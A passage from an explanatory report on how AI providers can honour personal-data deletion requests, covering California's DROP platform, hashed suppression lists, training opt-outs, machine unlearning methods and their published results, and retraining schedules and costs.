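*CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* (White) reports that only 30% of registered brokers began processing requests in the first week of August. By early October, DROP had over 550,000 users. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) states that at least one broker had deleted data for 99% of them, and at least 100 brokers had deleted data for 70%. *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reports that on 24 November the agency's departing director put the number of users at more than 600,000, with an average of over 200 deletions each.

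These numbers are impressive for a system that takes people about ten minutes to use, when writing to 200 companies separately would take days. But Tobin points out that the brokers report the figures themselves, and independent audits do not begin until 2028. A "deletion" may also cover a single phone number or a detailed profile. Tobin suggests that CalPrivacy publish the totals for each status, which would show how often brokers find no record of the person.

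### One hashed match, and how it fails

The example provider could use the same method when it buys a customer database for training. Suppose its suppression list contains two hashes for Müller, one made from her email address and one from her name, date of birth and postcode. Before hashing, the software converts everything to lower case, writes "ü" as "ue", and removes spaces and punctuation from names. The hashes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

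| Entry in the new data | Text before hashing | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIA MÜLLER, 14 May 1984, 34117 | miamueller1984051434117 | 7c1e | Match |
| Mia.Mueller@example.com | mia.mueller@example.com | b204 | Match |
| m.mueller@example.com | m.mueller@example.com | 51fa | No match |
| Mia Müller, 14 May 1984, 34119 | miamueller1984051434119 | e93d | No match |
| Mia Müller, accountant in Kassel | Date and postcode missing | None | No match |

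The third entry is her new email address, and the fourth has her new postcode after she moved across town. A person would easily see that these entries are probably about her, but the software can't recognise near matches because changing even one character produces an entirely different code. DROP partly solves this by letting users add more identifiers later. But in *Getting Ready to Use the DROP*, Kelley Drye expects many brokers to find no match if they file people under their own advertising identifiers.

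Shared identifiers cause the opposite problem. If the list contained a hash of only "miamueller", it would match every Mia Müller in the database. Likewise, the hash of a phone number shared by a couple would match both people. Under DROP, the data in such cases stay in place but may no longer be sold. A provider that trains models has no such middle option, because an entry is either in the training data or not. The example provider sends these cases to a reviewer.

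Hashing also protects people less than it seems to. Someone who obtained the list could check whether Müller was on it by hashing her name with every possible date of birth and postcode. Eighty years of birthdays and a dozen postcodes in Kassel give about 350,000 combinations, which an ordinary computer can try in under a second. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. DROP can't rely on such a key because hundreds of brokers must be able to compute the same codes, but a provider with its own list can.

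### A suppression list for web pages

Most training data is running text, and a newspaper article rarely gives a person's date of birth and postcode. For each person, the example provider therefore keeps the addresses of the deleted pages, the MinHash numbers of those pages for recognising reprints, and the person's name with a few context words. It encrypts the names and context words and lets only the filtering software and a few reviewers read them.

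After a year, the list covers 30,000 people. If each name appears on 400 pages of a new crawl, the software finds 12 million candidate pages. If context words such as "Kassel" reduce this to 15 pages per person, 450,000 remain. A language model can then judge whether each page is about the requester, which costs 450 euros at 0.1 cents per page. The model will sometimes let through a page about the requester or remove one about a namesake, so reviewers check a sample.

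People also need a way to take themselves off the list. If Müller opens a new practice in five years, she may want the next model's training data to cover it. DROP requests similarly stay in force only until the person withdraws them.

### Whether AI developers fall under DROP

An ordinary AI developer probably doesn't have to process deletion requests made through California's DROP. CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship and sells it to third parties. A company that scrapes the web for its own models collects such information but normally doesn't sell it. DROP also excludes publicly available information (Manatt, *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*, 2026), which would include much of what such a company scrapes.

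A developer that sells a dataset containing non-public personal information could still be a data broker, even if many of the people in the dataset have accounts with its chatbot. According to *IAPP Global Privacy Summit 2026* (2026), California decides whether a direct relationship exists for each set of data, not for the company as a whole. California law recognises that AI systems can contain personal information, but CalPrivacy does not appear to have settled whether a company sells that information when it sells access to a model that can reveal it.

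DROP does affect AI developers that buy from brokers. Under CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), brokers must disclose when they register whether they shared data with generative AI developers, or sold it to them, in the past year. A false answer costs $200 a day. Once a broker has deleted someone's data, it can't sell that data to a developer, but DROP's procedure doesn't recall data already sold, so a developer that bought a profile before the deletion still has it. If someone instead sends a deletion request directly to the broker under California's general privacy act, the broker must also notify the companies that bought the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

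### Opt-outs aimed at AI training

Several other systems are meant specifically to keep material out of AI training. The start-up Spawning created a Do Not Train registry where artists and website owners can list their images and sites. Stability AI agreed in 2022 to respect these opt-outs in the third version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Meta has a form where people can object to its use of their Facebook and Instagram posts. Website owners can also use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay out, including GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI.

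| System | Who can use it | Who must obey | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | California residents | Registered data brokers | Brokers' own reports, which show deletions for 99% of users |
| Spawning's registry | Artists and website owners | Nobody, apart from companies that agree to | No independent measurement known |
| Meta's form | Facebook and Instagram users in Europe | Meta, under the GDPR | No independent measurement known |
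| robots.txt | Website owners | Mostly voluntary; EU law requires respect for copyright opt-outs | Server logs, in which owners have caught some crawlers ignoring the file |

None of these would help Müller much. She cannot use DROP because she lives in Kassel. Only the newspaper can change its robots.txt file, and it may want AI companies to read its articles. An objection to Meta covers her own posts but not a neighbour's post about her. Spawning's registry lists works and websites, so it has no entry for a person others write about.

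She therefore has to object to each AI company separately. The CNIL encourages developers to find technical ways for people to object before anyone collects their data, and mentions shared objection lists as a possible model. Such a list would save Müller from writing to each company, but it could not rely on hashes like DROP's, because they would match very few web pages. It would have to give every participating company her name and enough context to recognise her, so a leak at any one of them could expose everyone on the list.

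## Removing many people from model weights in batches

Deleting Müller's pages affects the provider's next model, but the current one will stay in service for months. In 1,050 of this month's granted cases, the current model can produce the disputed statement from its weights. Unlearning tries to change those weights directly.

Training a new model without the texts behind a statement would remove their effect exactly. Approximate unlearning instead briefly trains the finished model further, using two collections of text. The forget set holds the texts whose effect the provider wants to remove, such as a newspaper article about Müller. The retain set is a sample of the other training data, whose effect should stay. Researchers often draw this sample at random, but *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) pairs each target in the forget set with its own retain examples. For Müller, these could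 be pages about other accountants in Kassel and other women with her name.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the measure of surprise that WikiMem also uses. Gradient ascent instead adjusts them to raise the NLL of the forget set. If the model gives the word "fraud" a probability of 60% after "Mia Müller was convicted of", the NLL of that word is 0.51. It rises to 4.6 when the probability drops to 1%, and to 9.2 at 0.01%. The NLL has no maximum, so an engineer has to decide when to stop.

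Most methods add a term for the retain set. In the general form that Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, gradient ascent then looks for weights that minimise

−(average NLL on the forget set) + λ × (average NLL on the retain set)

A larger λ protects the retained texts more strongly. With λ = 0, the software only lowers the forget set's probability. This is risky because the weights that make "fraud" likely after Müller's name also help the model write about fraud in general. The model may become less likely to produce the word after every "convicted of", and with further training it may stop producing sensible sentences. The retain term counteracts this mainly for the kinds of text in the retain set.

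Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, pushes less hard as the probability drops. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. NPO minimises

(2/β) × average of ln(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that the engineer chooses. Differentiating this shows that each step pushes the text's log-probability down with a force of 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, the force is 1 at the start, 0.67 when the probability has halved, and 0.18 when it has dropped to a tenth. Under gradient ascent, it stays at 1 throughout. NPO therefore damages a model much more slowly, but it may also leave more of the targeted information in place.

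### Why repeated updates do damage

Both methods can work acceptably when applied once. But a provider that receives requests every day has to apply either method repeatedly, each time to weights that the previous round already changed.

In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) removed 12 artistic styles from an image generator, one after another, and in a second test did the same with 12 kinds of object. After a few removals, the generator had trouble with styles and objects the researchers had not targeted, and after all 12 it no longer produced meaningful pictures. It kept far more of its abilities when the researchers instead returned to the original weights and removed all the targets together.

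They attribute the difference to drift, the distance d between the current weights and the original ones. Drift grew sharply with one-by-one removal but stayed almost constant when they removed everything together. They also derive a limit on the harm. The change in the model's loss on retained material is at most

g × d + ½ × h × d²

where g measures the slope of that loss at the original weights and h its curvature. Near the end of training both are small, so a short move does little harm. But doubling the distance quadruples the second term.

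The model can also drift because requests from different people share ordinary words, so repeated rounds can make it avoid "convicted" or "accountant" altogether. A later round can also undo an earlier one, because training on the retain set may restore a statement the provider had removed. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) warns that errors too small to notice in one round can accumulate over several.

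The provider can process requests one by one, in monthly batches, or cumulatively, which means returning to the original weights each time and removing everyone who has asked so far. With 1,050 people a month, the work compares as follows:

| Method | Starting point | Removals in month 12 | Removals over the year | Texts the provider must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | Weights after the previous person | 1,050, in 1,050 updates | 12,600 | The current person's |
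| Monthly batches | Last month's weights | 1,050, in one update | 12,600 | The current month's |
| Cumulative | Original weights | 12,600, in one update | 81,900 | Everyone's |

Pan and Wang consider it impractical to update a model for every request and expect providers to collect requests for periodic rounds. Cumulative processing limits drift best, but in this example it takes 6.5 times as many removals over the year. It also requires the provider to keep the pages that people asked it to delete. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) rules this out from the start because the data for a completed request are gone and later updates cannot use them.

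*When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) cites earlier studies showing that the order of requests can also affect the result. If so, how well the provider removes Müller's data depends partly on who made requests before and after her. Pan and Wang require that the result not depend on order, and cumulative processing meets this requirement more easily because everyone is in the same update.

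### FIT and 300 requests in a row

The longest published sequence of removal requests for language models seems to be in Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *FIT to Forget*, which shares several authors with the survey. Earlier tests typically stopped before ten requests. *FIT to Forget* first demonstrates the problem using gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. One removal had little effect, but in a sequence of 100, accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set had dropped steeply after 25 requests.

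Their method, FIT, makes three changes to the ordinary procedure.

The method starts with a filter for overlapping requests. Software splits each request into chunks and compares the meaning of each chunk with those of earlier requests. A chunk that resembles nothing earlier goes forward. If a chunk does resemble an earlier one, the software calculates the model's loss on the request with and without it. A clear difference means the chunk contains information of its own, so it also goes forward. For example, "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" are almost identical when compared by meaning, but the names are what each person wants removed.

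This matters for people who share a name, and the researchers included such people, with different details, in their tests. They then had the language model GPT-4o rate the sensitivity of the discarded text on a five-point scale. The averages for four models were between 1.5 and 2.0, which suggests that the filter mostly discarded harmless text. A provider would still need to check what the filter drops from each request, since a wrongly discarded chunk leaves someone's information in the weights. The filter also needs a record of earlier requests to compare with new ones.

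Next, FIT chooses an unlearning method for each request by measuring how strongly the model's loss reacts to small changes in the numerical representation of the request's text. If the reaction is weak, FIT can use a harsh method that trains the model on random answers. If it is medium, FIT uses NPO. If it is strong, FIT adds a term to NPO that keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to what they were.

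Finally, FIT limits where the weights may change. A language model consists of layers that process the text in turn. The software switches off one layer at a time, measures how much the loss on the request changes, and updates only the 25% of layers with the largest effect, or eight layers in a 32-layer model. The selected layers can differ between requests.

The researchers compared the unlearned model with a model trained without the forget set. The table gives the score for the forget set first, then the score for the retain set. Each score is 1 if the unlearned model behaves like the comparison model, and drops if it still reveals too much or does unnaturally badly on the texts.

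| Method | Llama-3-8B, 60 requests | Llama-3-8B, 300 requests | Qwen3-14B, 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.48 / 0.40 |
| NPO with predictions kept close | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.60 |
| ALKN | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.71 |
| O³ | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.89 / 0.78 |

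ALKN and O³ are earlier methods for handling repeated removal requests. ALKN is designed to change different weights for each request, while O³ leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small module that switches on when a question resembles a removed topic. O³ performed slightly better than FIT after 60 requests, but FIT performed better after 300.

FIT preserved the smaller model's general abilities well. After 300 requests, the model scored 65.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the comparison model scored 66.0%. With gradient ascent instead, it scored 24.4%, about the same as guessing among four answers. The larger model lost little knowledge with FIT, but its score on school mathematics fell from 84.8% to 74.3%, so a provider can't rely on one test of general ability.

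A retain score of 0.71 is also less reassuring than the knowledge test, because it means the model's results on retained records differed by 29% from the comparison model's. The damage therefore seems to mainly affect texts similar to the removed ones, which for the example provider would be information about other people.

The researchers tested FIT with parts left out and found that the choice of method mattered most. Without it, the scores on Llama-3-8B after 300 requests dropped to 0.14 and 0.07. They were 0.40 and 0.48 without the limit on layers, and 0.66 and 0.63 without the filter.

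These results all come from synthetic data. GPT-4o wrote 600 short samples, 200 each of personal information, copyright material and harmful content, and the researchers divided them at random into a forget set and a retain set. They trained the models on these samples shortly before removing them. The 300 requests could therefore contain at most two samples each on average. By contrast, a real person's details may be spread across dozens of web pages that the model saw at different points during months of training. The researchers also note that they fixed the sequence of requests in advance and tested no model above 14 billion parameters.

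### Tests with real people

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) includes real people, but only 20. All are well known, and Llama-3.2-3B had learned about them in its original training. The researchers removed them in five requests of four people each and used questions about 180 others as the retain set.

With gradient ascent, the usefulness score fell from 0.497 to 0.004 after the fourth request, then recovered to 0.366 after the fifth. A provider that tested its model only after the fifth request would have missed the drop to 0.004.

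The researchers' own method, COP, restricts the direction of each update. After every request, it stores a compact summary of the signals that the removed texts produced in each layer, so the provider doesn't need to keep the texts. Later updates may change a layer only in ways that don't alter its response to those signals, so they should neither restore the removed information nor suppress it further. With COP, gradient ascent ended at 0.485. A variant of NPO ended at 0.720 with COP and 0.620 without it, while ordinary NPO ended at about 0.60 either way.

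The researchers trained the model on questions about the 180 retained people and then used questions about the same people for part of the usefulness test, so scores above the starting value of 0.497 don't mean that unlearning improved the model overall. They also tested removal with the same questions they had used for unlearning, and did not try to recover the removed facts. They state that COP alone is not sufficient for legal compliance.

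COP can also run out of room in a layer. In these tests, each request could reserve up to 256 directions per layer, so a layer with 3,072 inputs could be full after twelve requests, after which no later request could change it. This is a strong reason to combine many people into one request, although a larger batch has to fit into the same 256 directions.

Results for the older methods differ between experiments. In Xu and colleagues' tests, ALKN still had a retain score of 0.62 after 300 requests. In Belieni and colleagues' tests with invented authors, it reduced a one-billion-parameter model's usefulness from 0.599 to 0.004 after five requests. The models, texts and measures differ, so neither result refutes the other, but a provider cannot use a published score to predict how its own model will perform.

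*A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* (2025) avoids accumulated changes by training a separate small module for each request and combining the modules. The method weakens each module's effect as more are added, so each would have much less effect in a model with a thousand modules than in one with five.

### Removing faces from image generators

For image generators, researchers have removed more people at once, mostly celebrities. The usual test set comes from *MACE* (2024) and has 100 celebrities to remove and 100 to keep.

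Some methods don't need any further training. The generator turns the words of a prompt into lists of numbers, and a matrix W (a table of weights) translates these into features of the picture. One method, UCE, calculates a change Δ to this matrix that minimises

‖(W + Δ)c₁ − Wc*‖² + ‖(W + Δ)c₀ − Wc₀‖²

Here c₁ stands for the celebrity's name, c* for a substitute such as "a person", and c₀ for everything the generator should still draw as before. The first part maps the name to the substitute's features, and the second preserves the rest. With many names, these aims start to conflict because each name requires a different change to the same matrix.

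Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, allow only rotations of the matrix, which leave the angles between its columns unchanged. They compared their method, OCE, with seven others on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using celebrity-recognition software to assess the pictures.

| Method | Removed celebrities recognised, 100 removed | Other celebrities recognised, 10 removed | Other celebrities recognised, 100 removed |
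|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| OCE | 3.4% | 96.9% | 94.4% |
| SPEED | 5.2% | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| MACE | 8.0% | 96.7% | 91.6% |
| UCE | 58.7% | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| FMN | 51.5% | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| ESD | 18.8% | 34.9% | 24.2% |
| RECE | 0.0% | 80.0% | 21.8% |
| CA | 0.8% | 87.3% | 11.1% |

RECE looks perfect in the first column, but it also made most of the other celebrities unrecognisable. OCE took 4.3 seconds to process all 100 people on one graphics processor, so the provider could easily repeat a cumulative update every month. But the tests covered only single batches, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old model, although the researchers also tried OCE on the newer FLUX.1.

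*SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most identities removed, up to 200, from a generator that produces only faces. The method trains the generator to replace each person's face with a different, natural-looking one. An older method, GUIDE, replaces every removed person's face with the same average face, so an observer might be able to tell who had asked for removal.

Even so, removing more people damaged the retained faces more. On a similarity scale where 1 means an identical face, retained faces scored 0.57 with SUGAR after one removal and 0.36 after 50. With GUIDE, the score fell from 0.33 to 0.01. Sixty study participants matched retained faces to the right person 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% of the time with GUIDE. The damage was greatest for faces that the generator represented similarly to a removed one, while randomly chosen faces hardly changed.

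The same happens in text-to-image generators. According to *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), removing one person can easily affect others because the model uses much the same information to draw all faces. With both their own method and an older one, the researchers found that removing Bruce Lee changed the pictures of Tom Cruise more than those of the three women they tested. In *TEA* (2026), software recognised 89.7% of other celebrities after one removal but 82.6% after ten.

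In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) tested removal on eight celebrities and checked the effect on four similar people for each, such as Joe Biden for Barack Obama. Methods that removed the target more thoroughly than theirs did 12 to 22 times as much damage to other pictures. With their method, similar people's faces had a similarity of 0.76 to those from the unmodified generator, compared with 0.16 for the targets' faces. The method works while the generator is processing a prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so it protects people only as long as the provider runs the model itself.

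Müller would gain little from any of this, since the example provider's generator cannot draw her from her name anyway.

### Recovery after further training or compression

A model that no longer repeats a fact may still contain most of what it needs to produce it. Researchers have shown that training an unlearned model a little further can bring removed facts back. The new training data need not mention those facts. Xu and colleagues, for example, tested FIT with retained texts, unrelated texts and a mixture of the two. Fine-tuning a model for a new feature is a similar process, so a provider could bring back the claim about Müller by accident.

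Compressing a model can also undo unlearning. Providers often store each weight with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.100 to 0.106 and the compressed format has steps of 0.02, both values are rounded to 0.10 and the change disappears. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models unlearned with methods designed to preserve usefulness retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after compression to four bits per weight.

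Large changes to the weights damage the model, but small ones are easy to reverse, so FIT updates a quarter of the layers as a compromise. After compression and after training on mixed texts, FIT had the best forget scores of the methods compared, and it remained competitive in the other two tests. The provider should therefore run its removal tests on the compressed model that users get, and repeat them after every round of fine-tuning.

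### Removing data and suppressing answers

Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argued in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that people expect unlearning both to remove the influence of particular data from a model and to stop the model from producing certain output, but achieving one does not guarantee the other.

A filter only suppresses output. Even if the provider removed every page about Müller, the model might still call her a fraudster by combining what it learned from other pages. The murders in Holmen's case were invented, so there was nothing to put in a forget set. Cooper and colleagues add that a model is distinct from its outputs, and that harm also depends on what people do with those outputs. A law that requires "unlearning" may therefore not reliably remove information from a model or prevent harmful outputs.

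One reply is that suppression meets most requesters' needs. Müller complained about an answer, and she may not care which weights produced it. *CURaTE* (2026) takes this approach, although it calls it unlearning. It leaves the weights unmodified, so it can handle each new request almost immediately and keeps nearly all the model's knowledge even after a long series of requests. Belieni and colleagues object that the information remains in the model's parameters. O³ also depends on recognising the right questions, and any question its detector misses goes to the unmodified model.

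Another possible reply is that a retrained model provides a common standard. If a model behaves like one that never saw Müller's pages, the provider has removed their influence as far as anyone can observe, even if the model sometimes invents things about her. FIT's scores use this standard. It resolves the worry about vague goals, but the main objection remains, since a perfect score would not have helped Holmen.

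In their survey, Xu and colleagues take Cooper and colleagues' position further. They distinguish between deleting a record, suppressing an answer and changing the weights, and require separate evidence for each. A provider may claim removal only for the parts of its system that it has tested, including retrieval and memory.

Since the example provider treats its model as containing personal data, it records suppression and removal separately for each person.

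### Effects on the people who remain

Removing one person's data can make another person's data more vulnerable to privacy attacks. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) called this *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They trained image classifiers, removed the training pictures most exposed to membership inference (an attack that reveals whether a record was in the training data), and trained again. Other pictures that had been fairly safe became exposed, like the next layer of an onion.

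This is likely because how much a model memorises an article depends on what else is in the corpus. Suppose the corpus has one article about each of three fraud trials in Kassel, and two of the defendants have theirs removed. The third article is then the only one of its kind, so a model may depend on it more heavily and memorise its details.

Carlini and colleagues retrained their models, so the effect doesn't come from faulty unlearning. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with approximate methods. These methods made some records in the forget set safer but others more exposed, and could weaken protection for the remaining training data. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) extends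 the finding to language models, where removing some people's details could lead the model to memorise other people's.

None of these experiments shows how common the effect would be for a model trained on most of the web. A thousand people account for a tiny share of such a corpus, but the risk may be concentrated among those who resemble them. It would be unfair to Müller to refuse her request in order to protect a stranger, so the sensible response is to test the model after each batch. The provider can question it about a sample of people whose names, jobs and towns are similar to those of the people removed, and compare the answers with those it gave before the batch.

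### The tested scale and 1,050 people a month

The example provider's 1,050 cases a month come to about 35 a day. At that rate, it would receive 25 requests, the number that ruined a model under gradient ascent, in about 17 hours. It would take about 14 hours to receive 20 requests, matching Belieni and colleagues' 20 real people, and less than nine days to receive 300, the length of FIT's whole sequence.

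Each case is also larger than in the experiments. If every person has 12 pages in the corpus, a month's forget set holds 12,600 pages, compared with at most 600 short samples in FIT's tests. Even if only a third of the 1,050 people had pages usable for unlearning, the provider would exceed FIT's number of requests in the first month. The provider's model is probably also much larger than 14 billion parameters, and nobody has published results showing whether the larger size would help or hurt.

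No major provider, including OpenAI, appears to have disclosed that it uses unlearning to answer individuals' removal requests. Companies may be experimenting with it privately, but outsiders have no evidence of how well it handles real requests.

The example provider therefore tries to unlearn only those of the 1,050 cases in which a true and sensitive detail, such as a diagnosis, appears in the corpus and a single failure of the filter could do serious harm. We assume there are 50 a month. Each batch starts from the original weights and includes everyone selected so far, so the provider must keep these people's pages in the locked store until a newly trained model replaces the current one. After six months, the batch has 300 people.

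The provider compresses the new weights, then tests them on the people removed, on similar people, and on general ability. It deploys the weights only if they pass every test. If a batch fails, the provider keeps the old weights and tries a smaller batch. The filters for all 1,050 people stay in place in either case.

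## Setting the schedule for retraining

The example provider tries to unlearn only 50 of each month's 1,050 cases. For the other 1,000 people, the weights don't change until the provider trains a new model without their pages. The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy because it erases or corrects data in the model itself, but doesn't expect a new run for every request. A controller that still has its training data may retrain periodically and handle many requests in one run. If retraining would be disproportionately expensive, the controller may use other measures, temporarily or permanently.

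### How long an interval the CNIL allows

The CNIL sets no maximum interval between retraining runs. It accepts the extent of the retraining as a reason to extend the GDPR's response deadline by two months. If that is still too short, an organization can use filters "pending the next training of the model".

That wording assumes there will be a next training. A provider with a working filter and a date for its next model therefore seems to be in a fairly strong position, even if the date is eight months away. A provider that plans to keep the same weights indefinitely would have to argue that retraining is permanently disproportionate, and if its filter also leaks, it has little basis for making people wait.

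A court could be stricter, since Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay". The CNIL's position may also develop. According to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*, the CNIL planned to clarify further in 2026 how the GDPR applies to models that are not anonymous.

### The wait for a clean model

Suppose the provider releases a newly trained model every L months, and the data freeze comes d months before each release. The data freeze is the date after which the training data no longer change. If a reviewer enters a deletion just before the freeze, the person waits d months. If the reviewer enters it just after the freeze, the person waits L months for the next freeze and then another d. When deletions arrive evenly, the average wait for the freeze is L/2, so

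average wait = L/2 + d

longest wait = L + d

The example provider trains a new model every six months and takes four months from freezing the training data to releasing the model (both figures are assumed). People who request removal therefore wait an average of seven months, and at most ten, for the release of a model trained without their data. The GDPR allows one to three months.

| Months between new models (L) | Months from freeze to release (d) | Average wait | Longest wait |
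|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

A provider with a four-month lag cannot meet the three-month limit, however often it trains. To do so, it would have to start a run every month and release each model two months after its freeze.

The provider freezes its training data on 1 March and 1 September. Müller sent her request on 3 March, two days after the first freeze, so the first model trained without her pages comes out on 1 January, almost ten months later. For someone whose deletion went through on 28 February, the first such model comes out on 1 July.

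Between two freezes, 6,300 removal requests build up (1,050 × 6). Another 4,200 arrive after the second freeze but before the new model's release, too late to be included. The number of people waiting therefore rises to 10,500 just before each release and drops to 4,200 just after, and the filters have to protect all of them while they wait.

Training dates can also slip. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A six-week delay after the example provider's freeze would make everyone in the queue wait six weeks longer. The provider could at least apply its suppression list again just before the run starts, which would remove another 1,575 people's data from this model instead of the next one.

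Deleting pages during a run helps much less than deleting them before it starts. Training usually goes through the corpus in random order, so halfway through the run, each of Müller's 12 pages has a 50% chance of having been used already. The chance that none of them has been used is 1 in 4,096.

### New releases on old base models

Chatbot companies release models more often than every six months. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, so the gaps between the four releases were four, seven and eleven weeks.

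Most of these releases probably did nothing for people who had asked for removal. Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, which can take months, the model learns from the corpus and becomes a base model. In post-training, which is shorter, it learns to follow instructions and reason. A developer can apply new post-training to an old base and release the result under a new name, but the model still contains whatever the base learned about Müller.

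The Deep Feed's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.5* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The Deep Feed is a small news site, but other evidence supports this account. According to OpenAI's notes, o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that OpenAI relied on heavier post-training for GPT-5 because a larger pretraining run followed by post-training would have taken too long.

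L in the formula must therefore be the time between new base models. If that time is 14 months, as it apparently was for OpenAI, and the lag is four months, people wait 11 months on average and 18 at most. Frequent releases help only people whose data entered the model during post-training, for instance through chats that the company used as examples.

### What a run costs

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to track the cost of the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 it had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. An earlier Epoch AI study of 45 leading models found that training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year.

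These sums cover only the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final runs of all the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The final runs' share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, though all three estimates are rough.

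A provider that retrains with a known recipe on a cleaned corpus doesn't have to repeat the original experiments, so it can't cite the cost of developing the model to argue that retraining is disproportionate. It does have to pay for new safety tests.

We assume one run costs the example provider 100 million euros. A run just for Müller would cost the full sum, while a run for 6,300 people would cost about 16,000 euros per person. If the provider was going to train a new base model anyway, leaving out these people's pages costs almost nothing beyond the work of finding them. High costs can therefore justify refusing an extra run, but they hardly justify leaving someone's pages in a run that is already planned.

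### Sharded training

Researchers have looked for ways to get the same result as retraining without repeating the whole run. The best-known method is SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, describe it in four steps:

1. Divide the training data into S shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange between the models.
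3. Feed each model its shard in slices, and save a copy of its weights before adding each slice.
4. Combine the models' answers, for instance by majority vote.

To remove a record, the provider retrains only the model for that record's shard, starting from the copy it saved before training on the slice that contains the record. The other models were never trained on the record, so the removal is exact.

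With 100 shards, one request costs at most a hundredth of a full run. But a random record misses a particular shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and K random records all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected share of shards that the provider has to retrain is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 100 shards, removing 100 records would affect an average of 63% of the shards. Removing 1,050 records, a single month's requests, would affect over 99.99%, so the provider would have to retrain almost everything. Handling the requests one at a time would take much more computation, since 1,050 retrainings, each a hundredth of a full run, add up to 10.5 full runs.

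Bourtoule and colleagues found that the savings disappear above three requests per shard, when about 95% of the shards need retraining. They expected requests to stay below this limit in practice because Google's delisting figures suggested that requests would concern only about a millionth of a dataset. But the savings depend on the number of requests per shard rather than the fraction of the dataset, and a millionth of a ten-billion-page corpus is 10,000 pages.

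Removal requests to the example provider can affect more shards than they would if each person had only one record. Müller has 12 pages, so removing her data could affect up to 12 shards if the pages are in different ones. Nine people like her would affect about two thirds of all the shards.

More shards would help, but *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the provider then has more models to train and maintain. To keep the affected share at half for 1,050 single records, the provider would need about 1,500 shards. Each model would be trained on less than a thousandth of the corpus, and the chatbot would have to run all 1,500 models for every word.

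Accuracy falls well before that. With 20 shards, SISA processed eight requests on a simple shopping dataset 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points.

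Bourtoule and colleagues reduced this loss by starting every shard's model from a shared base trained on public data. That works if nobody asks for removal from the public data, but with chatbots, people complain about the public web pages used to train the base.

### Replaying a recorded run

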